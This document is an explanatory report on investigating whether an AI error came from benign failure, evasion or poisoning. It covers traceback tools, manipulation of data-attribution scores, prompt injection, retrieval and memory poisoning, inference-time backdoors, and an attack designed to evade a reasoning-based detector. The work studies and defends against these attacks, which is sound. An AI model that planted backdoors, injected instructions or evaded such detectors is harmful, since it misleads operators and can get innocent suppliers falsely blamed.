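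Jia and colleagues found that the method can also do worse on unbalanced data, even when no one is trying to deceive it. The method's developers devised the countermeasures, and other researchers may find better ones.

*Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) examines a newer tool that traces harmful suggestions from programming assistants to poisoned code. The tool also missed almost no poisoned samples when attackers who knew its design tried padding the harmful code with unrelated material and adding misleading comments.

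### False flags

In a false flag attack, the attacker tries to make the investigation blame someone innocent, whereas the countermeasures above are all meant to hide the poison. Shan and colleagues warn of this risk but did not test it. They expect a false flag to be harder than ordinary evasion, because the attacker would need access to the training data and would have to fool the investigation as well as the model.

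An attacker can also mislead investigators by submitting poison under another supplier's name. Traceback would correctly find the bad examples, but the records would list the wrong supplier. *UTrace* describes a related tactic in which attackers spread poison over several users' datasets so that each looks less suspicious. It also warns that false accusations can have legal consequences for innocent data owners.

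The closest experimental evidence comes from data attribution, which scores training examples by their effect on a model's output. Some researchers propose paying data suppliers according to these scores, which gives suppliers a reason to inflate them. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) studies a scheme that pays for the 100 training examples that most influence each test output. The dishonest supplier cannot see the other suppliers' data or the scores, and may make only small changes to real examples.

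In one attack, the supplier knows what kind of data the developer uses and how it trains the model. The supplier trains substitute models and adjusts its images to score highly on them. This raised its share of the payments to between 206% and 456% of the original share. In the other attack, the supplier needs only the predictions of an earlier version of the model. It turns its images into adversarial examples and keeps their correct labels. Such examples are difficult for the model, so they have large gradients and tend to receive high scores. The supplier's share rose to between 185% and 643% of its original value.

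The 643% figure means that the share rose to about 6.4 times its original size. In that case, a supplier with roughly 1% of the data went from 0.98% of the credit to 6.31%. The smallest effect was on a CIFAR-10 network, where the share rose from 0.95% to 1.76%. Random noise alone raised it to 1.25%, so the careful design of the changes accounts for only part of that gain.

The supplier in these tests increased its own credit over many outputs. The experiments did not test whether it could also shift the blame for one chosen error onto somebody else. They show that a high influence score can result from a supplier inflating its own credit rather than from sabotage. Traceback by unlearning does not use such scores, so the results do not directly apply to it.

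The person who trains the model can also manipulate the scores. In *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) leave the data unchanged and assume that someone calculates the scores honestly. The trainer slightly alters the model so that a chosen training example becomes the most influential. This worked for 64% to 88% of the chosen examples and lowered accuracy by at most 3%. The attack is possible because many models are about equally accurate but depend on different examples.

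Yadav and colleagues tested only logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, on features from a larger network. They measured influence on a whole test set rather than on a single error. They also proved that some examples can never reach the top of the influence ranking, whatever the trainer does. As defences, they suggest cryptographic proof of honest training and a check that the model minimises its training loss.

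Later work has found more weaknesses than remedies. In *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores*, Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi (2025) manipulated another common measure of influence with access only to the model's outputs. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) partly addresses the problem by calculating how far a score could move if the training data changed slightly. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) found that research still rarely considers participants who manipulate their scores. *Attribution-Based Compensation Is Incentive-Incompatible for LLMs* (2026) notes that a few outliers with large gradients can dominate influence scores, especially in language models. Dividing each gradient by its length, as Hammoudeh and Lowd do, should remove the outliers' advantage, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

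Retraining protects an accused supplier better than any score, because comparing models trained with and without the supplier's data directly tests whether the error depended on that data. Training new models also removes any influence of a dishonest trainer.

Even if the error depends on the supplier's data, the supplier may be innocent. Its photographs might contain a natural backdoor, such as an accidental link between hats and cats, that an outsider noticed and exploited. Retraining would show that the error depended on those photographs, but the attack would still be evasion.

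## Separating the causes in language models

An image classifier's input usually comes from one source, such as a camera. A large language model's input, called the context, can include the operator's instructions, a user's request, passages retrieved from a database, results from other software and notes saved in earlier sessions. Different people may have written these parts, and an attacker who controls any one part may be able to change the model's answer.

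*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) explains that a language model processes everything as one sequence of tokens, with no structural distinction between instructions and data. The model can therefore follow a sentence in a retrieved document as a command if it reads like one. The model also cannot reliably identify which source a passage came from, so its explanation of an answer is poor evidence of what caused it.

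### Attacks that leave the parameters unchanged

A jailbreak is a request that a user writes to make a model do something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into material that the model processes for someone else, such as an email or a web page. Retrieval poisoning means adding or altering documents in the database that a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system searches for passages. Memory poisoning means planting misleading notes in the storage that a system keeps between sessions. These attacks can overlap. A planted document may contain just a false statement, but it may also contain an injected instruction.

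For an investigator, the most useful question is whether the attack changed the model's parameters:

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Do the parameters change? | Main repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user's own request | No | Filter requests or harden the model |
| Prompt injection | Material the model processes | No | Filter the material and limit what it can make the system do |
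| Retrieval poisoning | Documents in the database | No | Delete the documents and restrict who can add more |
| Memory poisoning | Saved notes | No | Delete the notes and block their source |
| Data poisoning | Training data | Yes | Remove the bad data and retrain |
| Tampering with weights | The stored model | Yes | Replace the model |

The first four are forms of evasion, because the model stays the same. But planted documents and notes stay in the system even if the model is retrained, and they can affect many later requests, so the errors look like a lasting fault in the model. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) found that an attribution tool misattributed to the model all 64 failures they tested that were caused by poisoned memory.

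### When "poisoning" and "backdoor" mislead

Researchers often use "poisoning" for attacks that never touch the training data. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for false texts in a retrieval database, although it notes that these texts do not directly alter the parameters of the language model or the retriever. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) cites the NIST taxonomy for a definition of data poisoning that covers "training or inference data".

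An investigator who reads "the system was poisoned" in an incident report might therefore search the training set, drop a data supplier and retrain the model, while the planted document stays in the database. The report should specify which data the attacker changed and whether the model was trained on it.

The term "backdoor" can mislead in the same way. *STAR* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies "inference-time backdoors", in which an attacker puts a trigger and misleading reasoning steps into the prompt or the operator's instructions. The model then reasons its way to the attacker's answer, but its parameters don't change. Scanning the weights or comparing them with a clean copy would reveal nothing, because the model is clean.

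Their detector examines the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. For each token $r_t$ of that reasoning, it compares the token's probability with and without the input $x$:

$$s_t = \log P_\Theta(r_t \mid x, r_{<t}) - \log P_\Theta(r_t \mid r_{<t})$$

Here $r_{<t}$ is the reasoning so far. Reasoning that an attacker has forced should be likely with the input and unlikely without it. The detector subtracts a fixed allowance from each difference, keeps a running total and raises an alarm if the total gets too high.

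With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector caught at least 98% of standard attacks on two models with 8 billion parameters. Results on larger models were less consistent, and in one test on a 32-billion-parameter model it caught only 66%. Park and colleagues also tried an attack designed to avoid the detector by distorting the reasoning from the start. In one test of this attack on an 8-billion-parameter model, the detector caught only 7% of attempts, although the distortion also cut the attack's success rate by 87 percentage points. They did not test backdoors planted in training, but they expect those to produce the same pattern. If they are right, an alarm would show that something in the input forced the reasoning, but not whether the model had learned to respond to it in training.

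### A harmful message gets through

Suppose a company uses a language model to label incoming messages "harmful" or "harmless". For each message, the system retrieves five similar old messages with their labels and adds its saved notes. One day, the model labels a phishing message "harmless". The investigator has the full context from the log and runs these checks in order:

| Check | If the error persists | If the error disappears |
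|---|---|---|
| Replay the same context | Rules out a one-off random choice | Rules out nothing yet, as the log may be incomplete or the model may have changed |
| Remove the retrieved passages one at a time, then all together | With none left, shows that the passages were not necessary | Rules out the rest of the context as a sufficient cause |
| Clear the memory, with and without the passages | With both gone, rules out retrieval and memory poisoning as necessary causes | With the passages still present, shows that the error needed the saved notes |
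| Give the same context to the previous model version | Rules out training data added since then as a necessary cause | Rules out the context alone as a cause that works on any version |
| Insert a suspicious phrase into unrelated messages | Rules out an explanation specific to this message | Rules out a simple trigger phrase that works everywhere |

At every stage, the misclassification could well be an ordinary error. Apurba and colleagues built a similar system that labels network traffic by looking up past examples. On 499 test cases, with no attack on the system, it scored 0.27 on a measure that combines precision and recall and averages them over the categories. XGBoost, a conventional classifier, scored 0.68. A system this inaccurate will produce many puzzling errors without any attacker.

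Language models usually choose tokens partly at random, so replaying the context once is not enough. If the model answers "harmless" in 47 of 50 replays, the original error was probably not due to chance. If it does so in only 2, the error may have been due to chance, and each later check will need more than a hundred runs to show a difference.

The replay also has to restore everything else the system had at that moment. *AgentSentry* (2026) does this for AI agents by saving a snapshot when outside content arrives, then rerunning the next step with one part changed and the rest fixed. It points out that the same action could legitimately continue the user's request or result from planted content, so reading the content is not enough to tell which.

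**Removing passages.** If removing a passage makes the error disappear, the passage was necessary for the error, but that doesn't show that anyone planted it. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google's AI search summaries suggested putting glue in pizza sauce because the context included a joke from Reddit. The passage might also contain the trigger for a backdoor in the model. In that case, an investigator who stops here would report retrieval poisoning and leave the backdoor in place, so the passage should also go through the last two checks.

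If the error persists after each single removal, the result is easier to misread, because two planted passages may each be enough to cause it, like the two suppliers in the retraining example. The remedy is again to remove all the passages, then restore them one at a time.

Apurba and colleagues' system examines the passages another way. It represents each past example as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares this with the average embedding for each label. A phishing message that an attacker has relabelled "harmless" still lies closer to other phishing messages, but so would one mislabelled by accident. In their tests, injected instructions changed the label 35% to 55% of the time when the system retrieved one document, but only 0.6% to 2.4% of the time when it retrieved several.

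**Clearing the memory.** The investigator should clear the memory on a copy, because the saved notes and their dates may show who planted them. Finding the responsible note can be slow. *DriftGuard* (2026) points out that testing the retrieved notes one at a time requires a full replay for each, in which an agent has to generate all its actions again. Some attacks also spread their content over several notes that look harmless individually, so restoring notes one at a time can miss these attacks.

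If the error persists without passages or notes, the remaining possible causes are the message, the operator's instructions and the model. Comparing the instructions with an approved copy will show whether anyone has changed them.

If the previous version of the model classifies the disputed message correctly, the newer training data may have been poisoned. The new version's error could also be an ordinary side effect of retraining, or an attacker may have tuned the message to that version. To weigh the result, the investigator can collect ordinary phishing messages that the new version misses and count how many the previous version catches. If it catches half of them, its correct answer on the disputed message at most doubles the odds of new poisoning relative to benign error.

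**Looking for a trigger phrase.** The investigator deletes parts of the message, or of any passage that proved necessary, until the error disappears. The investigator then inserts the part whose removal fixed the error into a few hundred unrelated phishing messages, and a neutral phrase of the same length into another set for comparison. If the suspect phrase causes errors on most of the messages in the new version of the model but not in the old one, that is strong evidence of a backdoor. If it causes them in both versions, it could be an injected instruction, a natural backdoor or a trigger planted before either version.

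Rewording the phrase can help to distinguish an instruction from a planted trigger. An instruction should usually still work when reworded, because the model responds to its meaning, while a trigger may depend on the exact wording. If no phrase works on other messages, the model may still have a backdoor with a more complicated trigger, such as a writing style, or it may have been poisoned without a trigger.

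### Tracing an answer to its context

Context traceback automates the search for responsible passages. It searches the text the model had when it answered, whereas the traceback described earlier for image classifiers searches the training data.

TracLLM, developed by Wang, Zou and colleagues, divides the context into groups of passages. It measures how much each group raises the probability of the disputed answer when added to different combinations of the other groups. It then keeps the highest-scoring groups, splits each in half and repeats the process until only single passages remain, five by default.

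*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the model's attention weights, which indicate how much each token in the context influences the model's representation of each token in the answer. Simply averaging the weights across a passage works poorly because most tokens carry little information and attention may be split among several malicious passages. AttnTrace therefore scores each passage by its five highest-weighted tokens and averages the scores over 30 random samples, each containing 40% of the passages.

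The AttnTrace paper compares both with simpler methods on an 8-billion-parameter model. Three tests used documents with injected instructions, and three used false texts in a retrieval database. Each method reported five passages:

| Method | Precision, injected instructions | Precision, false texts | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one passage at a time | 17–21% | 24–34% | 19–464 |
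| Asking the model to cite its sources | 21–25% | 61–74% | 1–3 |
| Trying each passage alone | 94–98% | 74–87% | 2–5 |
| TracLLM | 94–98% | 78–89% | 96–645 |
| AttnTrace | 96–99% | 89–96% | 6–44 |

The attackers planted several passages, and each could usually cause the error alone. Removing passages one at a time therefore does badly, but testing each passage by itself does well. When two injected passages worked only as a pair, testing each by itself found 14% of the malicious passages, while TracLLM found 95%.

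Investigators often cannot see a commercial model's attention weights, but AttnTrace can use a smaller open model as a substitute. For answers from GPT-5, this method found 92% of injected passages and 97% of false texts. Precision for the false texts was only 58%, but the maximum possible was 60% because the method reported five passages and only three were malicious. AttnTrace also located most of the notes planted in the memory of a medical records agent.

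RAGOrigin, from Zhang and colleagues, needs only the database, the question and the wrong answer. It sorts the texts by similarity to the question and gives them to the system in batches, stopping when half of the batches no longer reproduce the wrong answer. It then scores each text in these batches on its similarity to the question, how well it predicts the question and how strongly it favours the wrong answer. Finally, it clusters the scores into two groups and labels the texts in the higher-scoring group as poisoned.

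In tests on five large databases, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of harmless texts and missed at most 1% of planted ones. Deleting the texts it flagged cut the attacks' success rate to 1% or less. A version of Shan and colleagues' image traceback, which the RAGOrigin team adapted to compare text embeddings, wrongly flagged 11% to 50% of harmless texts on one database.

These figures come from answers that attackers had successfully changed. TracLLM and AttnTrace always report a fixed number of passages, and RAGOrigin's clustering always labels one group as poisoned, so all three would flag some text as malicious even after a benign error.

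Retrieved passages are meant to influence the answer, so a passage's influence is not evidence of an attack. *AttriGuard* (2026), a defence for AI agents, tries to account for this by checking whether outside content caused an action beyond what the user's request justified. This requires judging what the request allows. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) warns that causal signals can make legitimate tool use look like an attack.

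### Tracing a code completion to its training data

Context traceback cannot help if the cause lies in training. *Beware What You Autocomplete*, from July 2026, considers a programming assistant that suggests insecure code after someone planted examples in its fine-tuning data, the smaller dataset used to adapt an already trained model. The provider has the dataset and the reported suggestion but kept no gradients from training, and the assistant retrieved no documents to examine.

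The paper's tool, CodeTracer, uses another language model to describe the flaw without details such as variable names. It finds the 500 training files with the most similar piece of code, then uses the same language model to check whether each contains the same unsafe logic.

Across eight attacks and three kinds of security flaw, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the planted files. Removing the files it flagged cut the attacks' success rate to 3% or less. Other methods transferred poorly to this problem. In the same tests, AttnTrace missed 59% to 99% of the planted files, and Shan and colleagues' method missed 17% to 89%.

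CodeTracer's reported false-positive rate of almost zero understates the risk to innocent programmers. In one test, it wrongly flagged 40 of 80,000 clean files, a rate of 0.05%. The attacker had planted only 20 files, so about two thirds of the flagged files were clean. CodeTracer looks for code that resembles the insecure suggestion, and honest programmers can write code with the same flaw.

CodeTracer also assumes that a backdoor caused the suggestion and that the user reported it honestly. Someone could fabricate a report to frame a particular contributor, so the paper suggests that a person review reports before the investigation starts.

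### How few documents can plant a backdoor

Before running any tests, an investigator has some estimate of how likely poisoning is. A study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute greatly weakens one argument for setting that estimate very low for a large language model, which is that one attacker could hardly control a noticeable share of the training data.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

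Those 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1% of the training text, which would have been about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

The researchers also fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The models behaved normally when given a phrase similar to the trigger, which supports the rewording test for planted triggers.

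A supplier's small share of the data is therefore a weak reason to rule that supplier out. However, the study measured how many documents an attack needs, but not how often people attempt one. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor whose trigger switched the model from English to German.

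An investigator should therefore treat poisoning as feasible without assuming it is common. In the phishing example, prompt injection requires much less of the attacker, who already controls the message. A backdoor would explain the error only if someone had planted it earlier, it had survived later training, and the sender had known the trigger or used it by accident.

The small number of planted documents also makes them harder to find by searching the training data. If the 13-billion-parameter model's training documents averaged 1,000 tokens, there would be about 260 million of them. A search that wrongly flagged one clean document in 10,000 would return about 26,000 clean documents along with the 250 planted ones.

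## Reaching a finding and assigning responsibility

An investigation usually ends with several results, each from a test that is sometimes wrong. Bayes' rule shows how to combine them. After a positive result, the odds of poisoning are the earlier odds multiplied by the test's hit rate and divided by its false alarm rate:

$$\frac{P(\text{poisoning}\mid +)}{P(\text{other cause}\mid +)} = \frac{P(\text{poisoning})}{P(\text{other cause})} \times \frac{P(+\mid \text{poisoning})}{P(+\mid \text{other cause})}$$

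Suppose that poisoning caused 500 of 10,000 puzzling errors, or 5%, and that a model scan catches 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 7% of clean ones. The scan would flag 450 of the 500 poisoning cases and 665 of the other 9,500. The probability that poisoning caused a flagged error would then be 450 out of 1,115, or about 40%.

The investigator then runs traceback on the flagged cases, with a hit rate of 97% and a false alarm rate of 1%. Traceback labels about 437 of the 450 poisoning cases and about 7 of the 665 others as poisoning. A case with that label has about a 98.5% probability of being poisoning.

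The example treats a poisoned model and an error caused by poisoning as the same thing. An investigator should count the scan as evidence about a particular error only after checking that the disputed input activates the backdoor.

### When both tests make the same mistake

The 98.5% figure holds only if the two tests make errors independently, so that traceback is wrong in just 1% of the 665 cases that already misled the scan. A natural backdoor makes such a low error rate unlikely. For example, if a model has accidentally learned to link hats with cats, the scan could find a pattern that produces the label "cat", and traceback could find the unpoisoned photographs that created the link. Both results would then wrongly point to poisoning.

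If traceback is wrong on 1% of all 9,500 other cases, it makes 95 mistakes. In the worst case, all 95 are among the 665 that the scan got wrong, and the probability of poisoning falls from 98.5% to about 82%. Traceback alone gives 84%, so the scan adds nothing in this case.

The true probability could be even lower, because the 1% rate may come from tests on ordinary errors, which rarely involve natural backdoors. If natural backdoors caused all 665 of the scan's false alarms, and traceback wrongly confirms half of them, the probability is about 57%.

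An attacker who plants a false flag breaks the assumption deliberately. If 100 of the 10,000 errors came from attackers who had built them to pass both tests, the probability would be about 80%. Adding a third test of the same kind might not help, because measured error rates describe accidental mistakes and the attacker may have prepared for that test too. Evidence from another source, such as delivery records the attacker could not edit, is more useful.

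An investigator can look for shared mistakes by running both tests on the same known clean cases. At these error rates, both tests would be wrong on about 0.7 cases in 1,000 if their errors were independent, and on about 10 if their errors overlapped completely. A few hundred cases might reveal a strong overlap, but confirming independence would take many thousands.

### Choosing the starting figure

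The starting probability matters as much as the tests. The same two positive results lead to very different conclusions:

| Starting probability of poisoning | After the scan | After both tests, independent errors | After both tests, fully overlapping false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.3% | 56% | 8% |
| 1% | 11% | 93% | 47% |
| 5% | 40% | 98.5% | 82% |
| 20% | 76% | 99.7% | 96% |

Nobody has good statistics on how often poisoning causes a puzzling error, so the investigator has to estimate the likelihood from the circumstances. A structured questionnaire can help. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) describes a risk assessment whose questions cover one system and one possible attacker at a time, such as an employee or a customer. One question is how easily that person could manipulate the inputs to the deployed model. The method combines the answers with published success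 rates for each kind of attack and ranks the risks.

An investigator could complete the questionnaire once for each suspected attack. If outsiders can send the model any input but only two employees can add training data, evasion should get a higher starting figure than poisoning. However, the scores that Shapira and colleagues calculate are not probabilities, since an easy attack can still be rare if few people have a reason to try it.

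An accused supplier will argue for a low starting figure, and the operator may argue for a high one. Investigators should therefore report the hit rates and false alarm rates separately from the starting figure, so that each side can repeat the calculation with its own estimate.

The same formula applies when the scan and the traceback disagree. If the initial probability of poisoning is 5%, a positive scan followed by a traceback that finds no poisoning lowers it to about 2%. A clean scan followed by a positive traceback raises it to about 35%. Both figures again assume that the two tests' errors are independent.

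Ruling out poisoning does not establish evasion. Suppose the investigator starts with probabilities of 5% for poisoning, 10% for evasion and 85% for benign error. If both tests come back negative, the probability of poisoning falls almost to zero, but that of evasion rises only to about 10.5%. To raise it further, the investigator needs evidence that favours evasion over benign error, such as a series of near-identical queries in the log or a computed alteration in the file.

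### The order of tests by level of access

The best order depends on what the investigator can see. In *SoK*, a survey of machine learning governance, Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues (2021) contrast audits that can use the model's internals, code and logs with audits that can only send queries. They argue that researchers usually have query-only audits in mind and have therefore been too pessimistic about auditing.

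| Step | Everything | Model but no training data | Queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Save the evidence and replay the event | Save the model and input, then replay the event | Save the input and answers, then repeat the query |
| 2 | Search the query log and compare the input with its original | Compare the input with its original | Compare the input with its original |
| 3 | Transform, blend and paste parts of the input | Transform, blend and paste parts of the input | Transform, blend and paste parts of the input |
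| 4 | Try the input on a clean twin | Try the input on a public model for the same task | Try the input on a public model for the same task |
| 5 | Run traceback, then measure its false alarms on known errors | Reconstruct a trigger, then repeat the search on comparable clean models | Ask the operator for logs and the model |
| 6 | Retrain with and without the flagged examples | Check whether the disputed input activates the same backdoor | Stop if the operator refuses |
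| 7 | Check who supplied the flagged examples and when | Compare the model with its official release and earlier versions | |
| Strongest likely finding | The error depended on particular examples from a known source | The input activates a backdoor, perhaps one added after a known date | A pattern in the input fools this model but not similar ones |

The investigator should first take the steps that preserve evidence, then run quick tests that might make the slower ones unnecessary. If the log contains a long series of queries converging on the disputed image, the investigator may never need to retrain the model. Retraining comes late because it requires a list of suspect examples. The investigator should look up the suppliers' names last, because knowing whom a result would incriminate can influence how people interpret it if it is ambiguous.

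An investigator who can only query the model should send the same set of ordinary inputs at the start and end of the work, to check whether the operator has updated the model in between. The service may also block the tests as a suspected attack unless the operator has agreed to the investigation.

### When "undetermined" is the right finding

The investigator should report the cause as undetermined if another reasonable starting probability would change the conclusion, or if the conclusion depends on an unchecked assumption. For example, two positive tests raise a 1% starting probability of poisoning to 93% if their errors are independent, but only to 47% if their false alarms overlap, so an investigator who does not know which applies has not established poisoning.

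Missing evidence can have the same effect, for example if the operator has overwritten the model that failed. With only query access, an investigator may be unable to tell whether a sticker that works on many inputs is a universal patch, a natural backdoor or a planted trigger. Without provenance records, even an investigator with full access to the model may not be able to determine whether anyone planted a trigger.

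An "undetermined" finding should still be informative. It can list the causes that the tests made unlikely, the causes that remain, and the evidence that would decide between them. For example, "The sticker caused the error, and we cannot tell whether anyone trained the model to respond to it" is useful because the operator can filter out the sticker at once and ask the developer for the training data.

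The operator can act before it knows the cause. Without accusing anyone, it can filter similar inputs, send doubtful cases to a person and keep recent data deliveries out of the next training run.

### Who did it, and who has to answer for it

Establishing whether evasion or poisoning caused a misclassification does not identify who carried out the attack, and the attacker may not be the only one responsible for the harm. Chandrasekaran and colleagues use "accountability" to mean responsibility for a model's failures and "attribution" to mean the process of finding the responsible parties. They distinguish end users, model owners, model builders, data collectors, attackers and arbitrators such as regulators, and note that one party can have several of these roles. Detecting what kind of failure occurred has to come before attribution.

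Most of the techniques in the survey only detect attacks. Methods for detecting poisoning look for unusual examples or distortions in the model, which can help identify an altered file but not the person who altered it. For adversarial examples, the survey warns that few detectors have been tested against an attacker who adapts to them, which could undermine any attempt to hold someone accountable.

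A finding of evasion points to whoever supplied the input, but that person may not be the attacker. A driver's car may send its classifier a photo of a stop sign without the driver knowing that someone else put stickers on the sign. Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest that detectors of unusual inputs could help hold the people who submit them accountable. That conclusion is too hasty for a system with a camera, because its users don't choose what the camera records.

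Poisoning points to someone in the data supply chain. Traceback can narrow the search to one delivery, but it cannot distinguish a dishonest supplier from one that copied a web page a stranger had altered.

Whether the cause was evasion or poisoning, the developer may be answerable for weak precautions. Calo, Evtimov and colleagues argue in *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (2018) that failing to anticipate and address such tricks is as irresponsible as having inadequate computer security. Adequate precautions are harder to define. Even the best-defended image classifiers still fail on roughly a third of images under standard attacks, so a successful evasion does not by itself show carelessness. A developer who trained on anonymous uploads without recording who sent them would have a weaker defence against a charge of carelessness.

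Two of their hypothetical cases show how the answers can differ. In one, an engineer at a driverless car company finds a way to deface a stop sign so that the car speeds up, and reports it to the founder. The founder takes his own cars off the road, then defaces signs near a competitor's plant, and one of the competitor's cars crashes and injures someone. The mechanism is evasion, and the founder carried it out. The engineer discovered the method but only reported it. The competitor did nothing to cause the attack but may still have to explain why its car relied on one easily fooled classifier.

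In the other case, a start-up invites internet users to rate behaviour as risky or cautious and trains a credit-scoring model on their answers. Some teenagers upload thousands of pictures of skateboarders and rate them all as cautious. One of them, whose social media page is full of skateboarding pictures, gets a loan and defaults. The loan application may be honest, so examining it would not reveal the poisoning. The whole group poisoned the model, one member benefited, and the start-up had invited anyone to supply its training data.

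### Records and human review

Provenance records connect a technical result to a person. A useful record lists each example's supplier, labeller and date, along with the model versions that used it. In their survey, Chandrasekaran and colleagues also discuss datasheets, in which data collectors describe how they gathered and processed a dataset. A datasheet can show that a supplier followed sensible procedures, but according to the survey, there was no known method to formally guarantee that a dataset is free of poison.

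A technique called proof-of-learning can be used to check the training itself. The developer logs the order of the data, the settings and the model's intermediate parameters. A trusted third party can then repeat parts of the training and check that the results match within a tolerance. The technique was designed to prove ownership of a model, but the log would also help an investigator distinguish poisoned data from tampering. If repeating the training on the recorded data reproduces the logged parameters, the error can be explained without assuming that someone overwrote them. The tolerance is necessary because some of the randomness in training is hard to record, but it also means that small changes could go undetected.

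Good logs are hard to keep. They take up storage, developers may not know in advance what an investigator will need, and any personal information in the inputs must be removed before an auditor sees them. An attacker may also target the log. Still, Chandrasekaran and colleagues conclude that a model should never be separated from its logs, and the cases where missing records leave the cause undetermined support that conclusion.

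Human reviewers are poor at spotting well-hidden poison, but they can recognise an innocent explanation that no test checks for, such as an ambiguous instruction to the labelling contractor or a software update that rotated a batch of images. To make the review more reliable, the investigator can mix the flagged examples with unflagged ones from the same supplier and not tell the reviewers which are which. If the reviewers find as many faults in the unflagged examples as in the flagged ones, their comments do not support the accusation.

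The accused supplier should also have a chance to respond, because it may hold records that the operator has never seen and has the strongest reason to look for mistakes in the analysis.

A wrong accusation can cost the supplier its contracts and reputation. It also costs the operator a source of good data, and possibly a lawsuit, while the real attacker stays free to try again. The standard of proof should reflect these costs. Suppose that accusing an innocent supplier does 20 times as much harm as failing to accuse a guilty one. Accusing is then worthwhile only if the probability of guilt, $p$, satisfies

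$$p > 20(1-p)$$

which means about 95%. Pausing the supplier's deliveries needs much less. If a needless pause does half as much harm as continuing to accept poisoned data, a probability above one third is enough. In the worked example, the scan alone would justify a pause.

Both tests together gave a 98.5% probability of poisoning, but an accusation also depends on who was responsible. Suppose that, if poisoning occurred, there is a 90% chance that the records name the right supplier, and that, if they do, there is a 70% chance that the supplier altered the images itself rather than just passing them on. The probability that this supplier deliberately poisoned the model is then 0.985 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 62%.

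### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act treats benign errors and attacks separately. In the European Commission's text, *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which covers benign errors. A separate paragraph on attacks requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, model poisoning through pre-trained components, and adversarial examples.

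Nolte and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, likewise note that unintended outputs can come from the model, the input or the training data, with or without an attacker. An earlier version of their paper found shortcomings in the Act's robustness and cybersecurity provisions. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness without giving a number, so a successful attack is not automatically a breach. A developer's best evidence would be a record of the measures it took against that kind of attack.

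These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. This amending law, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full, took effect on July 27, 2026. Article 15 will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education and law enforcement, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Article 15 would probably not apply to the sign-reading camera in a car, because the Act leaves vehicles mostly to their own safety laws.

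The Omnibus also revised a rule that could help investigators. The provider of a high-risk system (the company that develops it or puts it on the market) must have a written agreement with any third party that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act, and breaking this rule can now lead to a fine. The text does not mention training data by name, so a provider that wants provenance records from a data supplier should require them in the contract.

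Under the European Commission's text of *Article 73*, a provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died and 2 days for a widespread infringement. The duty depends on a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the AI system and the harm, so a provider cannot wait until it knows whether evasion or poisoning caused the error. It may file an incomplete report first.

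After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. Retraining or unlearning on a copy should be safe, but replacing the only stored version of the model or deleting a planted document from the live database could break this rule. Providers of some systems, including those built on the provider's own general-purpose model, report to the Commission's AI Office, which can also order them to keep data and documents.

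The start date of the reporting duty is less clear. The Future of Life Institute's page on *Article 73* gives August 2, 2026, and the Omnibus did not postpone that article. But the duty covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules that define them. The exemption for older systems also suggests that the duty will have little effect before December 2027. A cautious provider would preserve evidence and prepare to report now.

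Official guidance has not resolved this. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives early warning and clear accountability as aims of the reporting duty. The Commission was due to publish the final version by August 2025 but had not done so when the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, described the amended timetable in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

### Whether fooling a model counts as hacking

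The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) summarises the act as prohibiting intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, exceeding authorised access, and causing damage to a computer without authorisation. Someone who puts stickers on a stop sign does not log in to a computer, so the prohibitions on access may not apply.

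Calo and colleagues find that the act could be read either way. A prosecutor could argue that the altered sign transmits "information" to the car's computer and endangers the public. Courts have interpreted the law broadly when safety was at stake. In *United States v. Mitra*, for example, the court counted a radio signal that jammed a police dispatch system as a transmission.

The defence could reply that the attacker bypassed no security measure and that the car's camera was working as intended. In *United States v. Kane*, a player won money by pressing the buttons of an electronic poker machine in an order that exploited a software flaw. The court accepted that the machine was a protected computer but did not treat the player's conduct as hacking.

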